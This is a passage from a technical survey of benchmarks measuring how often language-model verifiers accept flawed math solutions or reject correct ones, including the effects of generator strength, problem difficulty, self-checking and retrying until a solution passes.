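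| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.9% / 88.9% | 95.1% / 83.5% | 95.6% / 80.2% | 91.7% / 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.3% / 81.6% | 79.3% / 78.1% | 54.6% / 61.4% | 68.0% / 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% / 70.0% | 76.6% / 54.4% | 58.4% / 45.8% | 65.6% / 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96.9% / 62.8% | 93.1% / 46.3% | 92.6% / 38.7% | 90.9% / 36.6% |
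| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 96.9% / 72.5% | 94.6% / 43.3% | 94.1% / 31.0% | 90.5% / 28.2% |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 95.3% / 53.1% | 90.1% / 48.0% | 87.3% / 35.7% | 86.3% / 29.8% |

Every verifier located fewer errors as the problems got harder, but they differed in how often they accepted correct solutions. On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct located only 28.2 percent of first errors but still accepted about nine in ten correct solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview located more errors but rejected almost half of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. A strict verifier and a lenient one can have similar F1 scores. On OlympiadBench, QwQ scored 57.8 and the more lenient Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 54.6.

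A verifier's detection rate is at least as high as its location accuracy, so these figures give only an upper limit on how often flawed solutions pass. On OlympiadBench, o1-mini accepted at most 19.8 percent of flawed solutions, so it was at least 4.8 times as likely to accept a correct solution as a flawed one. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the limit is 61.3 percent and the ratio is at least 1.5. The true ratios could be much higher.

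These models date from 2024, but researchers still use the benchmark. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared several PRMs on it and found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from early 2025, was the strongest overall.

### Planted errors in PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include particular kinds of error, such as a missing condition or a contradiction between two steps. The benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels. ReasonEval-7B, one of the PRMs they tested, classified 95.5 percent of the correct steps as correct but only 21.2 percent of the wrong steps as wrong. For GPT-4o, the figures were 82.9 and 58.2 percent. On a score that combines performance on both kinds of step, the best models reached 68.8 and human evaluators 83.8.

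Planting errors lets researchers control the kind of mistake, but the results may not apply to mistakes that models make themselves. A planted error replaces a step in a solution that was on track to reach the right answer, so it may not fit the text around it. When a model makes its own mistake, the following steps usually build on it and can look consistent.

The labels have weaknesses too. Volunteers checked 10 percent of the items for Song and colleagues and judged a little over 92 percent of the edits correct and reasonable. The benchmark also counts redundant steps as errors, though they do not make a solution wrong. One category contains only valid alternative solutions, and MetaMath-13B scored 99.5 on it but 49.4 overall, a pattern that a model would produce if it accepted nearly everything.

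### Recent olympiad problems and stronger generators

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on the kind of work where people need them most. They collected 80 problems from ten recent competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each write one solution per problem. They then removed unsuitable responses, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5 percent answer open-ended questions, so a verifier can seldom rely on recalling the final answer.

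Marking took 52 annotators more than 500 hours. Each solution went through an initial marking, which took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review. The annotators followed a strict standard:

- A step had to be both correct and sufficiently justified.
- Any step that depended on an earlier error counted as wrong.
- If the proof as a whole left out a case, its last step counted as wrong, which gives an omission a place in a step-by-step format.

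The annotators marked 1,080 steps as correct and 780 as wrong. The published percentages imply that 42 solutions were correct throughout and 158 were flawed, with an average of about five wrong steps per flawed solution.

Scores were much lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, even for the same task of naming the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B dropped from 78.3 to 37.3. It accepted 55.6 percent of the correct solutions and located the first error in 28.1 percent of the flawed ones. Pandit and colleagues tuned the PRM thresholds on 100 solutions from Hard2Verify itself, so a badly transferred threshold can't explain the drop. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct dropped from 58.0 to 2.5 because it accepted nearly every solution. These declines reflect harder problems, but also stronger generators, mostly open-ended tasks, and annotators who demanded more justification.

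### What an acceptance was worth on Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues also asked verifiers to label every step, and counted a solution as accepted if the verifier labeled all its steps as correct. This gives true pass and false-acceptance rates for whole solutions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates and the implied counts.

| Verifier | Pass rate on correct solutions | False-acceptance rate | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Precision of acceptance |
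|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 6.3% | 13.5 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 9.5% | 8.5 | 69% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.1% | 20.3% | 4.3 | 54% |
| o3 | 90.5% | 24.1% | 3.8 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.6% | 41.1% | 2.4 | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.6% | 42.4% | 2.3 | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 1.2 | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 97.6% | 83.5% | 1.2 | 24% |

Overall, 21 percent of the solutions were correct. Among the 46 that GPT-5 accepted, 78 percent were correct, so its acceptance was useful evidence, but 10 were flawed. Because the sample is small, GPT-5's true false-acceptance rate (the share of flawed solutions it accepts) could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5 to 11 percent on solutions like these. Acceptance by GPT-4.1 or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct barely changed the odds that a solution was correct.

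The weaker verifiers failed because they marked nearly every step correct. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct approved 98.4 percent of the correct steps but flagged only 10.1 percent of the wrong ones. GPT-5 approved 94.4 percent of the correct steps and flagged 78.7 percent of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues observe that verifiers rank in roughly the same order as their ability to solve very hard problems, and suggest that a verifier may need a minimum solving ability.

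On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 rejected 93.7 percent of the flawed solutions although it flagged only 78.7 percent of the wrong steps. The rejection rate is higher because one flagged step is enough to reject a solution, and a flawed solution in this benchmark usually contains several wrong steps.

### How far location accuracy understates detection

We can use the same step labels to check where each verifier placed the first error. Pandit and colleagues publish balanced scores for this, from which we can calculate location accuracy and compare it with the detection rate for the same verdicts.

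| Verifier | Detection rate | Location accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 32% | 6% |

Inferring the share of flawed solutions that Gemini accepted from its location accuracy alone would give 49 percent, about five times the true rate. ProcessBench's low location scores may exaggerate false acceptance in the same way, though perhaps by less, because Hard2Verify gives a verifier more wrong steps to flag after the first.

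The detection rate can also overstate how well a verifier finds errors. A verifier may reject a flawed solution because it marks a sound step as wrong, while missing the real error. It would have rejected a correct version of the solution for the same reason.

### Two errors that a verifier accepted

Pandit and colleagues read the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, on olympiad problems and found that it often accepted claims that were only partly supported.

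In one solution to a problem on the shortlist for the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators objected that the two sides were equal only at one point, so their coefficients need not match. For example, the polynomials x² and 2x are equal at x = 2 but have different coefficients. Seed-OSS-36B marked the step as correct and did not mention the unproved generalization.

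The second example comes from the 2024 shortlist. Claude Sonnet 4 had to cover every real number α that is not an even integer. It wrote α as m + β and handled the case where m is odd and β is at least 2/3 but below 1. The annotators noted that it ignored the case where m is even and β lies between 0 and 1/3, which includes α = 2.1. They also said it did not sufficiently justify using Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how evenly certain sequences spread over an interval. Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step as well.

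A verifier that only checks whether each written line looks valid can easily miss both errors. To find them, it has to compare the result proved with the result claimed, and list the cases a complete proof would cover.

### Thinking time, votes and prompts

Verifiers scored higher when given more time to reason. Raising the reasoning effort setting from low to high increased gpt-oss-120b's step-level balanced F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct steps and on wrong steps, from 61.5 to 74.6. The same change raised the score of gpt-oss-20b from 59.7 to 70.9 and that of GPT-5 by a relative 12.3 percent. All three are OpenAI models.

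Pandit and colleagues sampled 32 low-effort checks per solution from gpt-oss-20b and took majority votes on each step, using groups of 4 to 16 checks. The votes did not do meaningfully better than a single check. Pandit and colleagues suggest that verification is sequential, so careful attention to each step helps more than several rushed judgments. The quick checks may also have mostly missed the same errors.

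In ProcessBench, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 34.6 on OlympiadBench with one check and 57.8 with a vote over eight checks. Much of this gain may come from a change in decoding rather than the number of checks. The single check used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, while the eight checks used random sampling.

The prompt also affected how well verifiers found errors. Pandit and colleagues asked verifiers either to identify the first wrong step directly or to label every step. Labeling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 on first errors from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. The researchers think that labeling each step makes a capable verifier check more closely.

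The separate rates suggest a different explanation for some models. With labels on every step, they became less likely to reject correct solutions but no better at locating errors. Gemini's pass rate on correct solutions rose from 52 to 81 percent, while its location accuracy fell from 53 to 51 percent. Seed-OSS-36B's pass rate rose from 88 to 98 percent, but its location accuracy fell from 30 to 20 percent. The pass rate rose for 19 of the 23 language models in the comparison. GPT-5 was one of the few that clearly improved on both measures.

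### Models judging their own solutions

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to approve correct steps in their own solutions than in those of other models. Gemini approved 92.9 percent of its own correct steps and 85.1 percent of GPT-5's. Both models caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini, unlike GPT-5, was worst at finding errors in its own work. All three models found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator. Claude had trouble finding errors in the stronger models' solutions.

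Pandit and colleagues also asked whether a model verifies a solution better than it writes one. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the model had got right with the share of its later verdicts on those steps that matched the human labels. The share of verdicts that matched was higher on most problems. They take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the generator.

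This comparison is a weak test. If six of a solution's ten steps are correct, a verifier that approves all ten will agree with the annotators on six, which matches the generator's score without finding any errors. A verifier that beats that score has some ability to tell correct steps from wrong ones, but not enough to make its acceptance of a solution trustworthy.

### Accepting a solution from a weak generator

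Only 4 of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 were fully correct, although more than half of its steps were correct. The odds of a correct solution were therefore 4 to 68, or 1 to 17.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and rejects 90 percent of flawed ones. On average, it would accept 3.6 of the 4 correct solutions and 6.8 of the 68 flawed ones. An accepted solution would therefore have about a 35 percent chance (3.6/10.4) of being correct.

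Pandit and colleagues break down verifier performance by generator only for individual steps, so there are no exact whole-solution rates to replace the assumed 90 percent. The rates for all 200 solutions give a rough substitute:

| Verifier | Chance that an accepted Claude Sonnet 4 solution is correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% |
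| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6% |

The figures for the first two are probably too low, because Claude Sonnet 4's errors were easier to catch than the other generators'. If GPT-5 accepted 3 percent of its flawed solutions instead of 6.3 percent, the first figure would be 63 percent.

The base rate is also uncertain. Four correct solutions in 72 are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 13 percent. Over that range, a solution accepted by the verifier that is right 90 percent of the time would have about a 17 to 58 percent chance of being correct. For that chance to reach 90 percent at the observed base rate, a verifier would have to accept fewer than 0.7 percent of flawed solutions, even if it never rejected a correct one.

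### Results with verifiers from 2026

Newer models have not all become better verifiers. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on Hard2Verify with the original step-by-step prompt and got a step-level balanced F1 of 85.3, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8. With their own prompt, which tells the verifier to report only specific, well-grounded defects, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5.

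The prompt affects the score, so comparisons with the 2025 results need care. gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6 with the original prompt but only about 69 with the new one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 83.1 with the original prompt therefore doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro is worse. The Claude models do seem to have improved. Opus 4.6 flagged 62.5 percent of wrong steps, compared with 43.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 a year earlier, but it still missed more than a third.

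Other work has tried to improve verification with existing models, for example by pooling several models' findings, as Wang and colleagues do, or by rewriting a proof into separate modules, as in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026). *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four open models with two frontier models on human-graded competition proofs. The smaller open models were at most about 10 percent less accurate, but up to about 25 percent less consistent when they judged the same proof again. Every model's accuracy depended on the prompt, so a single benchmark score may reflect the prompt as much as the verifier.

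*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives whole-proof rates for more recent models. Its VerifierBench contains 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral qualifying-exam problems. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those that a minor correction could fix. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the published rates.

| Verifier | Pass rate on valid proofs | False-acceptance rate | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
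|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 2.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% | 1.6 |

The flawed proofs in VerifierBench are unusually convincing, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which repeated checks by a smaller verifier had disagreed and removed those that were easy to judge. The low ratios therefore don't mean that verifiers got worse after 2025. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, accepted 20.3 percent of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify and 61.3 percent of those in VerifierBench. All these models would probably do better on an ordinary set of proofs. But the proofs in VerifierBench resemble those left after a weaker check has removed the obvious failures, and even the best verifier accepted more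 than a quarter of the flawed ones there.

The table also complicates the link Pandit and colleagues observed between solving problems and verifying solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b accepted nearly the same share of flawed proofs, but they differed widely in how well they wrote proofs for the undergraduate problems in the same suite. An automatic verifier accepted 59.0 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's proofs, second only to GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, and 20.5 percent of gpt-oss-120b's. A model may need to be able to write a valid proof to check one, but that ability does not ensure that it will look for errors in someone else's proof.

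Kong and colleagues also tested whether verifiers rejected proofs for the right reasons. They had gpt-oss-120b compare each written check with the experts' analysis, and its judgments matched those of human evaluators 96.7 percent of the time. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 73.3 to 55.1 percent when a rejection counted only if its explanation was sound, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation of the error.

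## How the solution's author, the problem's difficulty and the kind of error change the error rates

Differences in the problems, the generators and the selection of solutions could all help explain why gpt-oss-120b accepted so many more flawed solutions in VerifierBench than in Hard2Verify. Experiments that vary one condition at a time show more clearly how each affects the error rates.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

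In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters to both generate and verify solutions. Each model attempted each of 2,347 mathematics problems 64 times. The models then judged, without a reference answer, eight solutions per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, whatever the reasoning.

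The researchers measured detection rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, to isolate the effect of the generator. On these problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B. The survey *Checking the Checkers* cites this result as a fall from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator gets stronger. The figures match the original, but they cover only one verifier and two of the fifteen generators. The survey uses them to suggest that a verifier may get worse as a model improves during training, but the experiment compared different finished models.

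The general trend is better supported than the size of this one drop. Detection rates fell as generators got stronger for nearly every verifier, and the trend also held on sets of knowledge questions and language-reasoning problems. It held for two models that reason at length before answering, and for Qwen2.5-72B under two other prompts.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 percent of the incorrect solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83 percent of those written by Qwen3-32B. It was therefore at most 3.1 times as likely to accept a correct solution as an incorrect one when Llama-3.1-8B was the author, and at most 1.2 times as likely when Qwen3-32B was.

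Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to a change in the kind of mistake generators make. They had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. These problems became rarer as generators got stronger. A strong generator is more likely to omit a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which leaves no obvious sign of the error for a verifier to detect.

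Two other things may have widened the gap between 68 and 17 percent. Alibaba developed both Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, so the verifier and generator shared a developer at one end of the comparison but not at the other. Errors in the answer keys also affect the results more for strong generators. If 1 percent of the keys are wrong, they could account for up to 2 percent of the "wrong" solutions by a generator that fails half the time, but up to 20 percent of those by a generator that fails 5 percent of the time. When a verifier accepts a correct solution that the key marks wrong, the study counts it as a false acceptance. Neither effect explains why the trend also appears for verifiers from other developers and across the whole range of generators.

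### Hard problems mainly raise false rejections

The same study measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of the 15 generators and split the problems into four equal groups. Verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions as the problems got easier. Their detection rates showed no clear trend, except that the two long-reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems.

*Checking the Checkers* reports that GPT-4o's false-rejection rate was 49.0 percent in the hardest group of problems and 0.6 percent in the easiest, based on its verdicts on 5,000 correct solutions from each group. Other verifiers may have different rates.

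Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on a hard problem their own answer is more likely to be wrong. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the problem is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the color that Alice moved, so the answer is 1/3. GPT-4o also counted six outcomes, two of them favorable, but gave 1/5 as the answer and rejected a correct solution.

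GPT-4.1-mini found a solving mistake of this kind in 39.1 percent of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems. This kind of mistake is therefore a major cause of the false rejections, but it doesn't explain most of them.

Some apparent errors may be disagreements about what the question means. In one language-reasoning problem, a premise is that platypuses are mammals, and the task is to decide whether it follows that they are reptiles. The answer key gives "uncertain", presumably because no premise rules out an animal being both. Qwen2.5-72B approved the solution's reasoning but rejected its answer in favor of "no".

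### Whether a verifier must be able to solve the problem

Across all the problems, models that solved more were also better at judging solutions. Within a narrow range of difficulty, the link was sometimes much weaker. Zhou and colleagues measured verification by balanced accuracy:

- On mathematics problems with an average success rate of 20 to 30 percent, Qwen3-32B solved about 60 percent and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 percent, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70 percent.
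- On problems of medium difficulty, solving ability and balanced accuracy rose together almost in a straight line.
- On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points.

In the last case, as with Claude Opus 4.8 on VerifierBench, solving ability alone did not determine how well a model judged solutions.

A simple model shows why solving ability helps when a verifier works by comparing answers. Suppose that the verifier solves the problem and accepts a solution only if its answer matches its own. Let v be the chance that the verifier's answer is right, and c the chance that, when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. If their errors are otherwise independent, then

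pass rate on correct solutions = v

false-acceptance rate = (1 − v)c

likelihood ratio of acceptance = v / ((1 − v)c).

| Verifier's chance of solving the problem | Ratio if wrong answers match 10% of the time | Ratio if they match 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 18 |
| 60% | 15 | 3 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 0.86 |

In the bottom right cell, an acceptance makes the solution slightly less likely to be correct, because a match more often means that the author and verifier made the same mistake than that both were right.

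Multiple-choice questions make accidental matches between the verifier's answer and the solution's answer common. With three options, a verifier that always picks a wrong answer rejects every correct solution and, if its wrong picks are random, only half of the flawed ones. Its balanced accuracy is 25 percent, whereas accepting or rejecting at random would give 50 percent. Zhou and colleagues give this explanation for the balanced accuracies below 50 percent that they found on hard language-reasoning problems. Open-ended mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so a match is usually better evidence that the solution is correct.

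Some solutions can be checked without solving the problem. For example, anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid by testing its rows, columns and boxes. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with Sudoku, logic and mathematics than with factual questions. A model needs much the same knowledge to check a factual answer as to give one.

### Models checking their own and related models' work

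A verifier is more likely to share a generator's mistake if the two learned from similar material. Lu and colleagues had models check their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Stronger models were lenient towards wrong solutions from themselves and from others in their family. When the solutions came from another family, stronger models accepted a slightly smaller share of the wrong ones than weaker models did.

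The researchers also measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. They did this for 24 pairs of related models and 108 pairs of unrelated ones. In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. This suggests that the effect varies with similarity and that using a verifier unrelated to the generator doesn't remove it.

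Another comparison covered models before and after their developers trained them to reason. The training made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 better at solving problems and at checking solutions from other model families, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong solutions.

Shared training can produce this pattern even if the verifier neither recognizes nor favors the solution's author. Suppose the generator and the verifier learned a theorem from the same texts, which left out a necessary condition. The generator applies the theorem in a case where it fails, and the verifier accepts the step because it recalls the theorem in the same incomplete form. Checking more carefully doesn't help, because the verifier relies on the same incomplete version each time. In the simple model above, shared training raises c.

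Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why self-checking gains so little. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Models that check their work while solving may already have corrected the errors they can detect. The remaining errors are ones they can't detect, so a second check by the same model will miss most of them too.

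Strong models' solutions resemble one another partly because strong models tend to reach the same right answers by the same standard methods. Some of the effect that Lu and colleagues attribute to similarity may therefore come from generator strength, just as some of the drop for Qwen2.5-72B may come from the generator and verifier being related models. Self-preference also isn't universal. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was not.

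All else being equal, a verifier from another developer is still the safer choice. But it may be less independent than a user expects, since *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading judges together amounted to only about two effective votes.

### Errors that no single line reveals

A problem used by Zhou and colleagues shows how differently errors can look to a verifier. Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Of the 36 equally likely pairs, 25 have two odd primes and one has two 2s, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

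Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted those sums as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution. The table below compares this real contradiction with invented errors.

| Kind of error | What the solution does | Its answer | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | Adds 1/36 and 25/36 to get 27/36 | 3/4 | Redoing the sum |
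| Contradiction | Calls the same pairs odd, then even | 1 | Comparing two lines |
| Missing case | Counts only pairs of odd primes | 25/36 | Listing the cases again |
| Misread problem | Assumes that Paul and Jesse choose different primes | 2/3 | Returning to the question |
| False premise | Lists the first six primes as 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 | 13/18 | Knowing that 1 is not prime |
| Unproved claim | Guesses a formula from lists of two and three numbers, then applies it to six | 13/18 | Asking for a proof of the formula |

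A verifier that reads line by line has a good chance of catching the first two, but it can still miss them. In their later steering study, Zhou and colleagues found a case where Qwen3-8B repeated a step's wrong arithmetic and then approved the step. The missing case and the misreading are harder to see because every written line can follow from the one before. A verifier can catch them by solving the problem independently and getting a different answer, unless it overlooks the same case or misreads the question in the same way.

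Comparing answers can't reveal the last two errors. The false list of primes still contains one even number and five odd ones, so the error doesn't change the result. The guessed formula happens to be true. A verifier can reject these solutions only by checking the premise against the correct fact or detecting that an argument is missing.

Strong generators seem to make few of the errors that are easiest to check. Guo and colleagues had experts classify the main error in each flawed solution by DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. Logical fallacies made up 59.8 percent, guesses 34.1 percent, and calculation errors, circular reasoning and mishandled inequalities together the remaining 6.1 percent. The guesses included patterns inferred from examples and never proved, as in the last row of the table. Seed-OSS-36B also missed an unproved generalization in one of the olympiad solutions from Hard2Verify.

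### Right answers reached by flawed reasoning

Guo and colleagues collected 204 problems, of which 146 asked for a definite answer and the rest for a proof. The annotators, graduate students with experience in mathematical competitions, had official reference solutions to compare with. Each annotation went through three rounds of review, each by a different expert. The counts for the 146 problems with answers show how much the source of the problems matters:

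| Source | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| OpenMathReasoning (online olympiad forum) | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

About half of the right answers (59 of 117) came with flawed reasoning. The models correctly answered roughly nine in ten problems from the first two sources, so checking only the answers would have raised little concern.

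The researchers also asked several models to judge the solutions and published F1 scores with flawed solutions as the positive class. For the OpenMathReasoning problems, the other published figures imply 30 sound solutions and 26 flawed ones, 22 of which had the right answer. Given those totals, each F1 score below matches only one set of counts if the verifier judged all 56 solutions.

| Verifier | F1 | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
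|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4 | 21 of 30 | 7 of 26 | 2.6 |
| o3-mini | 69.1 | 20 of 30 | 7 of 26 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.7 | 21 of 30 | 10 of 26 | 1.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 37.8 | 26 of 30 | 19 of 26 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | 41.9 | 22 of 30 | 17 of 26 | 1.1 |

QwQ-32B, which wrote some of the solutions, accepted 73 percent of the flawed ones. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more than a quarter of the flawed solutions and rejected nearly a third of the correct ones. The sample is small, so the ranking of verifiers with similar scores means little.

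In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem on a larger scale, with college-level questions in mathematics, science and engineering. They collected solutions from a range of reasoning models, had gpt-oss-120b check each one eight times, and kept only those on which its verdicts disagreed. Eighteen experts then marked whether each solution's final answer was right and whether the reasoning supported it. The resulting benchmark has about 2,530 solutions.

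In an example of what Wang and colleagues call a lucky guess, a solution calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π. The correct formula, πr², also gives 4π.

The paper reports that 16.98 percent of the solutions collected had a right answer but a flawed derivation. This figure probably describes only the benchmark, which excludes everything that was easy to judge, so it may not apply to ordinary solutions. The accuracies published for these lucky guesses fit a total of 429 cases, which is 17 percent of the benchmark's 2,530.

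The verifiers received the reference answer along with the solution. In these cases the reference answer doesn't help them find the flaw, because the solution's final answer matches it. The table shows how often each verifier accepted a lucky guess.

| Verifier | Lucky guesses accepted |
|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 95% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 91% |
| xVerify-9B-C | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% |
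| gpt-oss-20b | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54% |

The first three are specialized models built mainly to compare a final answer with a reference, which they do well. CompassVerifier-32B correctly judged 88.7 percent of the benchmark's final answers. Its acceptance is good evidence that an answer matches the reference, but almost no evidence about the reasoning behind the answer.

The other four are general models that were prompted to check every step and to presume the reasoning correct unless they found a fundamental error. The second instruction probably made them more lenient. A solution was included only if gpt-oss-120b gave conflicting verdicts on it, so that model's rate of near 50 percent is close to what the selection alone would produce.

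Developers often give a generator more attempts to improve results, but this can make lucky answers more common on hard problems. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of guessing the right answer on each independent attempt and no chance of finding a sound argument. It has a 40 percent chance of guessing the right answer at least once in ten attempts, and a 92 percent chance in fifty. Its success rate measured by final answers would rise steeply, even though none of its solutions would be correct. On problems the model can sometimes solve properly, extra attempts add both sound solutions and lucky answers.

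### What each condition does to the precision of acceptance

A strong generator raises precision by writing more correct solutions, which increases the base rate, but it also lowers precision because its remaining errors are harder to catch, which reduces the likelihood ratio. The following table covers each condition. The false-acceptance rates for the two generators and for lucky guesses come from the experiments, as do GPT-4o's pass rates on easy and hard problems. The two rows on kinship use the model of a verifier that compares answers. The other numbers are illustrative assumptions.

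| Condition | Correct before the check | Pass rate on correct solutions | False-acceptance rate | Correct after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker generator | 30% | 90% | 32% | 55% |
| Stronger generator, same problems | 80% | 98% | 83% | 83% |
| Stronger generator, problems it usually fails | 30% | 98% | 83% | 34% |
| Easy problems | 90% | 99.4% | 40% | 96% |
| Hard problems | 10% | 51% | 40% | 12% |
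| Unrelated verifier | 30% | 60% | 4% | 87% |
| Related verifier | 30% | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Right answers, half with sound reasoning | 50% | 90% | 54% | 62% |

In the second row, an accepted solution is probably correct, but mostly because the generator is good. The check raised the probability by only 3 percentage points, compared with 25 for the weaker generator. The third row is the most worrying because acceptance raises the probability only from 30 to 34 percent when a strong model is given a problem near the limit of its ability.

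Zhou and colleagues observed the same pattern on 181 mathematics problems that most models could solve. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions of Qwen3-4B, the share with the right answer rose only from 93.8 to 95.4 percent. Filtering helped weaker generators much more. It reduced Gemma2-9B's gap to the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

Difficulty lowers precision mostly because fewer solutions to hard problems are correct. With the assumed detection rate of 60 percent, the fall in the pass rate for correct solutions from 99.4 to 51 percent also halves the likelihood ratio of acceptance, from about 2.5 to 1.3. It weakens rejection as evidence of an error far more. A rejection is 100 times as likely for a flawed solution as for a correct one on the easy problems, but only 1.2 times as likely on the hard ones. A user who discards every rejected solution to a hard problem would throw away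 about half of the few correct ones.

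## What happens when solutions are selected or trained to pass

A false-acceptance rate measured on ordinary samples describes solutions that were not selected or trained to pass. If a system keeps generating solutions until the verifier accepts one, or trains the generator on the verifier's verdicts, a much larger share of the accepted solutions can be flawed, even if the verifier stays the same.

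### Trying again until something passes

Suppose a generator solves half of its problems 80 percent of the time and the other half 2 percent of the time. The verifier accepts 95 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones on both kinds of problem. If the generator attempts each of 1,000 problems once, the verifier accepts about 390 correct solutions and 59 wrong ones, so 87 percent of the accepted solutions are correct.

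Now suppose the system retries every problem until a solution passes. Each attempt at an easy problem has a 76 percent chance of producing an accepted correct solution and a 2 percent chance of producing an accepted wrong one, so the accepted solution is correct 97 percent of the time (0.76/0.78). For a hard problem, the chances are 1.9 and 9.8 percent, so the accepted solution is correct only 16 percent of the time. All 1,000 problems now end with an accepted solution, and half of them are hard, so overall precision is 57 percent. The table shows the intermediate cases.

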